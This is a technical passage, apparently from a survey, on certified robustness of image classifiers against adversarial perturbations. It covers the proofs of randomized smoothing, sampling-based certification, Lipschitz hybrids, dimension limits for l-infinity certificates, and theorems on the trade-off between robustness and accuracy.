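The noisy copies form a cloud around x. If an attacker moves x a short distance, the cloud moves too, but the old and new clouds still largely overlap. The vote can therefore change only a little, even if f's output changes erratically from point to point. The overlap depends only on the distance moved divided by σ, not on the number of pixels.

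### Three successive guarantees

The first proof came from research on privacy. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed a standard for databases under which changing one record may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^a and add at most b. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Let p_A be the winning class's share of the vote and p_B the runner-up's. After a small change to the image, the winner keeps at least (p_A − b)/e^a and the runner-up has at most e^a·p_B + b, so the winner stays ahead if

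$$p_A > e^{2a}\, p_B + (1 + e^{a})\, b.$$

Gaussian noise meets the privacy standard for changes of l2 length up to σa/√(2 ln(1.25/b)), if a ≤ 1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.989 and p_B = 0.011, the best choice of a and b gives a certified radius of about 0.28.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the privacy inequality with the Rényi divergence, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart. For two clouds whose centres are r apart, the divergence of order q is qr²/(2σ²). Running f on the copies can't make the clouds easier to tell apart, so the divergence between their votes is at most qr²/(2σ²). The paper then calculates the smallest divergence between two votes with different winners. The winner can't change while qr²/(2σ²) is below that value. For the same example, this method gives a radius of about 0.94.

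Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the vote shares can justify:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.841 becomes 1 and 0.977 becomes 2. In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29 and Φ⁻¹(0.011) is −2.29, so R is about 1.14, four times the first result for the same votes.

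### The proof for two classes

Suppose there are only two classes, A and B, and f classifies a fraction p_A of the noisy copies of x as A, with p_A above one half. If an attacker moves x by δ, the smoothed classifier still outputs A if f classifies more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ as A. The proof assumes nothing about f except p_A, so it has to cover the worst f consistent with that value.

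That worst f must answer A on a region that holds a share p_A of the old cloud. To make the new vote as unfavourable as possible, the region should hold as little of the new cloud as it can. The relevant quantity at each point z is the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one:

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{new}}(z)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(z)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\delta^\top (z - x) - \|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

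The worst f answers A on the points where this ratio is lowest, taken in increasing order until they hold a share p_A of the old cloud. Any other region with the same share of the old cloud replaces some of these points with higher-ratio ones, so it holds at least as much of the new cloud. This is the argument of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to decide which of two distributions produced a sample.

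The ratio depends on z only through δᵀ(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The worst region is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian, so for the half-space to hold a share p_A, the boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attacker moves straight towards it and reduces the vote for A to

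$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This lower bound is more than one half exactly when δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the certified radius. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.841, the boundary is 0.5 away. Moving x by 0.3 leaves a distance of 0.2, or 0.4 standard deviations, so A still gets at least 65.5% of the vote. Moving x by 0.5 could produce a tie.

With more than two classes, the same argument applied to the runner-up gives a second half-space on the far side of x. The runner-up's share can grow to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and setting this equal to A's smallest possible share gives the general formula. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Knowing p_B separately gives a larger certified radius when the losing votes are spread over many classes. If A gets 60% and no other class gets more than 10%, the general formula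 certifies a radius of 0.77σ, while assuming all the other votes went to one class certifies only 0.25σ.

### What tightness means

The worst-case f in the proof is a valid classifier that produces exactly the observed vote at x. For any δ longer than R, in any direction, one such half-space classifier makes the smoothed answer change at x + δ. Cohen and colleagues concluded that no point beyond the ball of radius R can be certified from the class probabilities alone. The set of provably safe changes under Gaussian noise is therefore exactly an l2 ball.

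The formula gives the largest radius that holds for every classifier with the same vote, but a particular smoothed classifier may be far more robust. If f is a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing doesn't change its answers and R equals the true distance to the boundary. At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues constructed classifiers with an unlimited true radius and a certified radius close to zero. Suppose σ = 1 and a one-dimensional f answers B within 0.61 of zero and A everywhere else. At zero, A wins with only 54% of the vote, so R is 0.1. But at every other point the noise lands in B's region less often, so the smoothed classifier answers A everywhere. Certifying a larger radius for this f would require information about it beyond the vote.

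### Estimating the vote

For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the vote has to come from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues gave two procedures, PREDICT for classifying an input and CERTIFY for computing its radius. In both, α is the failure probability the user chooses.

PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies and compares the vote counts of the two most common answers. If both classes were equally likely, their votes would split like tosses of a fair coin. PREDICT returns the leading class only if fair tosses would produce a split at least this uneven with probability α or less, and otherwise it abstains. With α = 0.001 and 100 votes divided between two classes, the leading class needs at least 67. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

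The certificate doesn't prevent an attacker from making PREDICT abstain. Near the edge of the certified ball, the vote may be nearly even, so PREDICT will often abstain even though the ideal smoothed classifier's answer hasn't changed. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear lead. In the example with p_A = 0.989 and σ = 0.5, the winning class is guaranteed at least 60% of the vote up to a distance of about 1.02, and a bare majority up to 1.14.

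CERTIFY works in four steps:

1. It runs f on a few noisy copies, typically 100, and guesses that the most common answer is the winning class.
2. It draws a much larger fresh sample, typically 100,000, and counts the votes for that class.
3. It computes a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α, and takes p_B to be at most one minus that bound.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, it returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise it abstains.

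The second step must use a fresh sample, because a class chosen for its high count in one sample will tend to have an inflated count in that sample. A wrong guess in the first step doesn't weaken the guarantee. The wrong class will rarely have a lower bound above one half, so CERTIFY will normally abstain.

Suppose σ is 0.5, α is 0.001, and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same answer. The observed share is 0.99, but the true share could be a little lower. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the value of p_A at which a count of 99,000 or more would have a probability of 0.001, which is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the certified radius is about 1.14. Using the observed 0.99 without a correction would have given 1.16, so with this many samples, the correction reduces the radius only slightly.

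Estimating the vote from samples reduces the certified radius much more when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which for n = 100,000 is 0.99993. This limits the radius to about 3.8σ, even if f gives the same answer everywhere and the true radius is therefore infinite. With σ = 0.25, no image can get a radius above about 0.95. The limit rises very slowly with n. By the same formula, a radius of 4σ needs about 218,000 unanimous votes (Cohen and colleagues put it at roughly 100,000), and 5σ needs about 24 million.

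The failure probability applies to each input separately. With α = 0.001, up to 10 of 10,000 certificates could be false on average. Cohen and colleagues also derived a small correction for certified accuracy over a whole test set. If the certified accuracy measured with CERTIFY is 60% on 10,000 images, the true figure is at least 59.8%, with 99.9% confidence.

Setting p_B to one minus the bound on p_A is simple, but it gives a smaller radius than necessary when the losing votes are spread over many classes. Estimating p_B separately is difficult because any class might be the true runner-up. The safe approach is to bound every class's share and divide α among all the bounds. With 1,000 classes, this leaves each bound a failure probability of one in a million, which makes the bounds wide. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) gives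 a counterexample showing that dividing α by only two, as some earlier work had done, is not valid. The paper's method uses the first small sample to merge the unpopular classes into one group. The group's share is at least as large as that of any class in it, so one bound covers them all. On ImageNet, this usually left three to five bounds instead of 1,000.

A more radical shortcut avoids running the network on noisy copies at all. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate the network near x by a linear function, derive from it a simple probability distribution over the classes, and draw the votes from that distribution. Their lower bound accounts for sampling error, but the radius doesn't account for the error in the approximation, so it is an estimate and not a certificate for the smoothed network. Their results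 suggest that this error is large. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and a network trained without noise, the method gave a correct majority vote on 85.4% of images, while ordinary sampling gave one on 8.4%. If the network really classified a clear majority of noisy copies correctly for 85% of images, ordinary sampling would have produced a similar figure.

### Smoothing is a Lipschitz constraint

The worst-case formula from the proof leads directly back to Lipschitz-bounded networks. Moving x by δ leaves class A with a vote of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives

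$$\Phi^{-1}\big(p_A(x + \delta)\big) \;\ge\; \Phi^{-1}\big(p_A(x)\big) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

Call Φ⁻¹(p_c) the score of class c. The inequality holds in both directions and for every class, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Per unit of distance, the leader's score can fall by at most 1/σ and the runner-up's can rise by at most 1/σ, so the margin between them shrinks by at most 2/σ. The certified radius is again the margin divided by this rate, or σ/2 times the margin, which is the formula for R. This version of the result also covers classifiers that average probabilities instead of counting votes. Cohen and colleagues credit it to later work by Salman and colleagues and by Levine and colleagues.

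Smoothing therefore gives any network a known limit on how fast its scores change, as layer constraints do for a 1-Lipschitz network. The limit comes from the noise and doesn't loosen as the network gets deeper, but the smoothed scores are averages that a program can only estimate.

Converting the vote share by Φ⁻¹ gives a larger certified radius than using the vote share directly. The vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), because the vote share of a half-space changes fastest when its boundary passes through the centre of the cloud. Using that constant alone, a winning class with 98.9% of the vote at σ = 0.5 would have a radius of 0.61. The vote share changes much more slowly when the vote is nearly unanimous, and the converted score accounts for this, which raises the radius to 1.14.

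### Hybrids of the two methods

Because both methods produce a Lipschitz bound, one can be used for part of the network and the other for the rest. Lecuyer and colleagues already allowed the noise to be added after the first layer, provided that training kept that layer from stretching distances. A certificate at the layer's output then also holds for the input.

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *SPLITZ*, developed this into a general method. They split the network in two, add the noise to the output of the first part, and smooth only the second. If smoothing certifies a radius R₂ at the split, and the first part stretches distances around x by at most a factor L, then the radius at the input is R₂/L. The factor L is local, so it holds only within some distance γ of x, and the certificate can't extend further than γ. The certified radius is therefore

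$$R = \max_{\gamma \ge 0}\; \min\!\left\{\frac{R_2}{L_\gamma(x)},\; \gamma\right\}.$$

For example, suppose R₂ is 0.6. If L is 0.5 within a distance of 1.0, then R₂/L is 1.2, but the certificate stops at 1.0 because that value of L holds only within that distance. Extending the distance to 1.1, where L is 0.55, raises the certificate to 1.09.

Shrinking the output of the first part reduces L but doesn't help by itself, because it also brings the classes closer together at the split, where the noise stays the same size. The gain depends on training the first part to suppress changes that don't matter for the class while keeping the classes apart. Zhong and Tandon therefore add the local Lipschitz bound to the training loss and usually split after the first layer.

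Delattre and colleagues (2025) instead smooth the whole network and use its Lipschitz constant to rule out the worst case in Cohen and colleagues' proof, a half-space classifier that jumps from certainty of A to certainty of B at its boundary. If a base classifier's class probabilities have Lipschitz constant L, they can only go from 1 to 0 over a distance of at least 1/L. Replacing the jump with a ramp of that width gives the smoothed score a smaller Lipschitz constant and so a larger certified radius. With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the constant near an even vote falls from 8.3 to 7.0. With σ = 1, the ramp is narrow compared with the noise, so the constant barely changes.

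This extra radius is a certificate only if L is a proven upper bound, and in their experiments it wasn't. They estimated the local constant by searching for the steepest change near each input, which the search can miss, and they describe the resulting accuracies as approximations. For ResNet-110, a standard 110-layer network, trained with noise of 0.5, the estimate was 19, while the provable bound from multiplying the layer constants was about 10 billion. For LiResNet, a network designed for Lipschitz certificates, the corresponding figures were 4.8 and 6, so a rigorous certificate looks more practical for that network.

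A low Lipschitz constant also makes the sampling more efficient. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, average the network's class probabilities instead of counting votes. By a standard inequality, the variance of such a probability under the noise is at most σ²L². Their confidence bound narrows as the observed variance falls. With 10,000 samples, α = 0.001 and a variance of 0.0625 (the limit for σ = 0.25 and L = 1), the allowance for sampling error is about 0.012, compared with about 0.019 for a bound that ignores the variance. The proof doesn't depend on an estimate of L, because the bound uses the variance measured in the sample.

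### Making the base classifier tolerate noise

The theorem holds for every f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images correctly. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against: on a 224 by 224 colour photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has an l2 length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. A training set of clean images contains nothing similar. In Lin and colleagues' ImageNet tests at that noise level, ordinary smoothing certified 0.4% of images at radius zero when the network was trained without noise and 56.5% when it was trained with noise.

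The simplest remedy, which Lecuyer and colleagues used and Cohen and colleagues adopted, is to add fresh noise of the same σ to every training image. Cohen and colleagues also explained why this suits the certificate. Training should increase the correct class's vote share, but each vote is either yes or no, so it provides no useful gradient. Replacing each vote with the network's probability for the correct class provides one. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is never more than the logarithm of their average, so minimising the usual cross-entropy loss on noisy images raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the approximate vote share.

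Li and colleagues, who had derived the Rényi bound, added a second term to the loss that penalises differences between the network's predictions on the clean image and on a noisy copy. Earlier researchers had used similar penalties as stand-alone defences, which attackers broke. Here the penalty only improves the vote, and the guarantee comes from the noise added at test time.

Training on noise also makes the network smoother. Delattre and colleagues (2025) found that the estimated local Lipschitz constant of ResNet-110 fell from 235 without noise to 27 with σ = 0.12 and 3.8 with σ = 1. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants did not fall similarly, so a certificate based on that product would not have reflected the improvement.

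Adversarial training can make the vote even more stable. SmoothAdv, a method by Salman and colleagues, attacks the smoothed classifier during training. It searches for the change to x that most damages the average prediction over several noisy copies, then trains the network on noisy copies of the altered image. Delattre and colleagues (2023) describe the effect as lowering the smoothed classifier's local Lipschitz constant. The search slows training, but an imperfect search does not invalidate the certificate, because CERTIFY computes it afterwards from the votes.

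All these methods require training the classifier again. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids this by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an unmodified classifier:

$$f(x + \eta) = f_{\text{clean}}\big(\text{denoise}(x + \eta)\big).$$

The theorem treats the two networks together as one base classifier, so the proof stays the same and requires no assumption about the denoiser. If the denoiser blurs an image or invents a detail, the vote may get worse and the radius may shrink, but the certificate remains valid. Lecuyer and colleagues had similarly placed a small noisy auto-encoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) in front of an existing ImageNet classifier, though they then trained the classifier a little further.

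Carlini and colleagues later used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise step by step, so they are already trained for the denoising that smoothing requires, and a single step is enough for each noisy copy. Anyone can then build a certified classifier from an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier. The drawback is that the denoiser, often a large network, has to run on each of the 100,000 copies.

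### Choosing the noise for each input

Standard randomized smoothing uses the same σ for all inputs. A low σ keeps more images recognisable but limits the certified radius to a small value, while a high σ allows larger radii but reduces accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that the σ giving the largest certified radius varies widely from image to image on CIFAR-10. The obvious idea is to choose the best σ for each input and apply the usual formula.

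That breaks the proof, which compares two noise distributions of the same width. For example, in one dimension, let f return B between 0.25 and 0.35 and A everywhere else. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, A gets 93% of the vote, and the formula gives a radius of 0.75. Suppose the rule for choosing the noise gives σ = 0.05 at x = 0.3. There B gets 68% of the vote, so the answer changes at a distance of 0.3, less than half the supposedly certified radius.

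Making σ change slowly is also not enough. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, noise with σ = 0.50 nearly always has a length within about 1 of 194, and noise with σ = 0.51 has a length close to 198. A worst-case f could use length alone to return A for one and B for the other. Sun and colleagues cite a result by Súkeník and colleagues that Neyman–Pearson-type proofs leave too little freedom to vary σ usefully.

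They solve this by requiring σ to be constant near the input. Suppose the rule selects the same σ everywhere within a distance R_σ of x, and the ordinary formula with that σ gives a radius R_c. Within the smaller of these two distances, the classifier is identical to an ordinary smoothed classifier with fixed noise, so the original theorem applies there regardless of which σ the rule selects further away.

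Sun and colleagues also use smoothing for the remaining step, proving that the selected σ is constant. A first network classifies the image by which noise level on a short list suits it. They smooth this network with a fixed σ at least as large as any on the list, and CERTIFY returns a radius R_σ within which the choice can't change. A second smoothed network then classifies the image with the chosen noise and gets its own radius R_c. The final certificate is the smaller of the two radii, so if R_σ is 0.9 and R_c is 1.14, it is 0.9.

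Either stage can fail because of unlucky noise samples, and the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. Running each stage at α/2 therefore keeps the overall failure probability to at most α, even if the two failures are not independent. To train the first network, Sun and colleagues estimated each training image's radius at every noise level on the list, using only 100 samples per level, and used the best level as the label. Errors in these labels affect the size of the radii but not their validity. At test time, the extra stage adds about 60% to the computation.

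Earlier methods kept σ constant by storing a region around each test input and reusing its noise level for later inputs that fell inside. The answer to one input could then depend on earlier inputs, and the system couldn't process inputs in parallel. The two-stage method doesn't need to store these regions. It can also choose between separately trained classifiers instead of noise levels. The same proof applies because the first certificate guarantees that every input within R_σ goes to the same classifier.

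## Theorems on how large a certified radius can be and what it costs in accuracy

Most of the certificates described so far hold inside l2 balls, but researchers often measure attacks in l-infinity. A large l2 radius can be tiny when converted to l-infinity, and theorems rule out doing much better with randomized smoothing. Separately, researchers have disagreed about whether a robust classifier must be less accurate.

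### Converting an l2 radius to l-infinity

Suppose an attacker may change each of an image's d values by at most e. Changing all of them by the full e moves the image by e√d in l2, so an l2 certificate of radius r covers this attacker only if e√d is less than r. In l-infinity the certificate therefore guarantees only

$$r_\infty = \frac{r}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

A 224 by 224 colour photograph has d = 150,528, and √d is about 388. An l2 radius of 1 guarantees protection when every value changes by up to 1/388, which is about 0.66 of a brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale. Image files store whole levels, so this certificate does not cover even a one-level change to every value. Attack tests on ImageNet usually allow changes of 4 levels, which would take an l2 radius of about 6.1 to cover. With 100,000 noisy copies, CERTIFY can't return a radius above about 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 1.6,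 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

Converting an l2 radius to a per-value bound shrinks the guarantee less for small images. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so an l2 radius of 1 is guaranteed to protect against changes of up to about 4.6 levels in every value, compared with a usual attack budget of 8.

A Lipschitz-bounded network can avoid the conversion if its designer limits how much each layer stretches distances in l-infinity instead of l2. The equivalent step for smoothing would be to replace the Gaussian noise with another kind, which Cohen and colleagues suspected might give natural guarantees for other norms.

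### Why other noise does little better

Three papers from 2020 showed that hope to be mostly unfounded. They cover the l-infinity norm and the l_p norms, which take the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes and approach l-infinity as p grows.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise drawn independently for each value from any symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that vote shares p_A (at least one half) and p_B can't certify an l_p radius larger than

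$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\; d^{\,1/2 - 1/p}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

At p = 2 the exponent of d is zero, so the dimension doesn't matter. At p = 4 the divisor is about 20 for an ImageNet photograph, and in l-infinity it is 388. Gaussian noise followed by the norm conversion depends on d in the same way.

The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the changes to all d values. It outputs A if the sum is below one threshold and B if it is above a second, higher threshold, with both thresholds chosen to reproduce the observed votes. Independent noise largely cancels in a sum, so the standard deviation of the sum is only σ√d. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean, both thresholds must lie within a fixed multiple of σ√d, where the multiple depends only on the votes. An attacker who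 raises every value by e raises the sum by ed. The vote is tied once ed reaches the midpoint between the thresholds, so the attacker needs an e of only some multiple of σ√d/d = σ/√d.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph vote 99% for A and 1% for B. Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 0.76 of a brightness level, and the theorem limits every other noise of this kind to 2.3 levels. Noise spread evenly over an interval is far worse, with a limit below 0.003 of a level even if the vote is unanimous. Changing the shape of the noise does not improve the vote either. On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues found that the shape hardly affected how often the base classifier was right for a given standard deviation.

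Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of independence in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They required smoothing to guarantee an l-infinity radius e for every base classifier whenever the winning class leads the vote by a set amount. They showed that the noise variance must then grow in proportion to e²d for at least 99% of the pixel values. Brightness has a fixed range, so on large enough images the noise obscures the image content.

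For a 75% to 25% vote and a budget of 4 levels on ImageNet, Gaussian noise would need σ = 9, and by Kumar and colleagues' formula any independent noise would need at least 4.3. Either would make the photograph unrecognizable. The explicit bound in Blum and colleagues' proof requires typical noise of only about 0.3, which a trained network can handle. Their theorem establishes how the noise must grow, but at ImageNet's size Kumar and colleagues' narrower theorem is stronger evidence that the noise must be large enough to ruin the image.

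*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) even allows the noise to vary arbitrarily from input to input. It requires that a class with a clear majority of votes still win after any change to the input within the certified radius, and that for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier receive noticeably different votes. Without the second requirement, noise wide enough to erase every image would count as perfectly robust. Together, the requirements mean that nearby inputs must have similar distributions of noisy copies, while distant inputs must have distinguishable ones. A geometric property of norms called cotype limits how closely the differences between these distributions can match the distances between inputs. For l-infinity, the resulting limit on the radius again shrinks as 1/√d.

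This result applies to any method that uses only the probability of the class under noise. Yang, Duan and colleagues proved it for two classes. It also applies to current methods for many classes, because they bound the probabilities of the most likely class and the runner-up separately, but it might not apply to a method that treated all the classes jointly.

### Ways round the limits

The formula of Kumar and colleagues describes how the radius shrinks if σ stays the same. Cohen and colleagues had already pointed out that it need not, because images in higher resolution tolerate more noise. Suppose a 56 by 56 picture is still recognisable at σ = 0.5. In a 224 by 224 version of it, a classifier can average each block of 16 pixels, which cuts the noise to a quarter, so it can tolerate σ = 2. The l2 radius is then four times as large. But √d is four times as large too, so the l-infinity radius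 stays where it was. Higher resolution can cancel the loss from the extra dimensions, but it brings no gain. Even the cancelling may be incomplete in practice: Yang, Duan and colleagues observed that the l1 radii at which smoothing certifies a useful share of images were of the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although an ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values. (ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes, which makes it harder at any resolution.)

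A more promising way around this limit is to measure more about the base classifier than a single vote. With σ = 0.5 and 84.1% of the vote for A, the worst case is a half-space with its boundary 0.5 away. With that half-space, A would get 97.7% of the vote at σ = 0.25. If the program also measures the vote at σ = 0.25 and finds 90%, the base classifier can't be the half-space, and the certified radius can grow. In 2022, Linyi Li and three co-authors proposed double sampling, which works this way. They proved that if the base classifier is right on every noisy copy whose noise is up to a certain length, the l2 radius can grow in proportion to √d, which cancels the division by √d. This condition is hard for a real network to meet. Collecting extra information also takes more computation. According to Yang, Duan and colleagues, a 2019 algorithm that collected many statistics of the base classifier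 was 100 times slower than methods that use only the vote.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) showed that discarding some of the noisy copies before counting votes can produce false certificates. A filter might discard copies that are implausible, or on which the base classifier is unsure, to exploit the structure of the inputs. If it discards nine copies in ten and A wins 90% of the rest, A has only 9% of all the votes. The usual radius formula is valid only for A's share of all the copies, because the share that the filter discards can change as the input moves. In one example with one-dimensional inputs and σ = 1, the filter keeps only copies below −1 or above 1. At −0.1, the class on the left has 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away.

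The formula stays valid if the retained set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of images with legal brightness values is convex, for example. For other sets, Khilji and colleagues restore a valid certificate by counting the discarded copies in the total. They tried this on CIFAR-10 with a published method that keeps only confident votes. At an l2 radius of 0.5, 60.1% of images counted as correct and certified under the uncorrected formula. They also looked for label changes inside the uncorrected radii of 128 images and confirmed 12. The valid calculation gave 32.0%, compared with 39.2% for smoothing with no filter, so filtering has so far caused errors more than it has helped get past the limits.

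### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Certified classifiers make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones do, and the next section gives the size of the difference. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. It constructs a classification task for which this is provably true.

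The label in their task is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, each an independent Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero. With 10,000 weak features and means of ±0.03, each one is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 barely affects the strong feature, but can move the mean of every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, so that the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier that relies on their average is then almost always wrong, while one that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

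No classifier can have high accuracy on this distribution both with and without an attack. In 5% of natural inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong class and the weak ones to the right class. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs on at most 1% of inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these cases. But when the attacker flips the weak features of an input whose strong feature is correct, the result looks exactly like one of these cases, and following the weak features now gives the wrong class. The classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%. For a classifier with 96% accuracy, the limit is 76%. More data doesn't raise these limits, because they follow from the distribution itself.

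*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that these attacks do not create proper adversarial examples. It uses a two-feature version in which an input with strong feature −1 and weak feature +3 belongs to class +1. The attack moves the input to −1 and −3, where nearly every natural input belongs to class −1, so a classifier is arguably right to change its answer. On this view, the ball is too big for the task because it includes points where the correct answer is different.

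To test whether the balls are too big for real images, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. If every such distance is more than twice the attack radius, the balls around images of different classes never overlap. The table gives the smallest distances they found, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

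| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image | Smallest distance between training images | Attack radius used in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The analysis of Restricted ImageNet and SVHN excludes a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. The ImageNet radius in the table is only 1.3 brightness levels, but the separation would be ample even for a radius of 4 levels.

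They proved from separation that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. The classifier assigns each input to the class whose nearest member is closest. If classes are at least 2r apart, an image that moves by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays correct. The distances to the classes, divided by r, are scores with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. The theorem does not apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues because the classes in that task overlap.

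The reply is convincing for the radii in the table, with three limitations. First, a finite sample can't show that no closer pair exists, although Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues note that such pairs must be rare if thousands of test images contain none. Second, the distances are measured in l-infinity. Two CIFAR-10 images that are 0.212 apart in l-infinity could in principle be only 0.212 apart in l2, if they differ in a single value, so the table doesn't show whether the reply holds for l2 radii of 0.5 or 1. Third, constructing the classifier in the proof requires every possible image of each class, which no training set provides.

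Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, make the corresponding case for 1-Lipschitz networks, showing that if two classes are separated, some such network classifies them without error. To test flexibility, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) with randomly assigned labels, and it memorised 99.96% of them. They attribute much of the accuracy that such networks lose to the default setting of the cross-entropy loss. A 1-Lipschitz network can't enlarge its scores to drive this loss to zero, so training widens the margins of easy images and gets fewer hard ones right. Multiplying the scores by a suitable constant before computing the loss counteracts this, and a small convolutional network trained this way reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

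But scoring each input by its distance from the most accurate boundary already gives the largest certificates that boundary allows, so increasing the radii further means giving up accuracy. They also studied the 1-Lipschitz classifier with the highest average certified radius, counting the radii of misclassified inputs as negative. On some distributions it is wrong nearly half the time, even though the two classes don't overlap. It can misclassify a few images of one class surrounded by many of the other, because drawing a boundary around them would shrink the radii of all their neighbours.

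### Smoothness and the number of parameters

That a smooth, accurate function exists does not mean a network of ordinary size can represent it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the size required. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples of dimension d, and its labels contain some noise that no function of the input could predict. If the model's training error is below the noise level, so that it has partly memorised the noise, then up to logarithmic factors its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

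$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About n parameters are normally enough to fit n examples. The theorem implies that a fit with n parameters has a Lipschitz constant of order √d, and that keeping the constant bounded as d grows takes about nd parameters. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the bound.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L, fixed before the data are drawn. If the labels are random, +1 or −1, the function must be near +1 on about half the inputs and near −1 on the others to fit them. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional Gaussians and spheres that makes every Lipschitz function nearly constant on most of the space. One of the two values must therefore have probability at most about exp(−d/L²), and the chance of fitting all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters amounts to roughly exp(p) distinct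 functions, again ignoring logarithms. For any of them to have a fair chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound. The bound also applies to smoothed networks, because averaging a network's scores over noise adds no parameters. It is close to the best possible, since a sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each example, fits all the examples with n(d + 1) parameters.

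Bubeck and Sellke also estimated how many parameters a robust network would need for real images, though they called the estimate highly speculative. They replaced d with a smaller effective dimension because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For ImageNet this suggested 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. The largest LipNeXt has two billion, still below that range.

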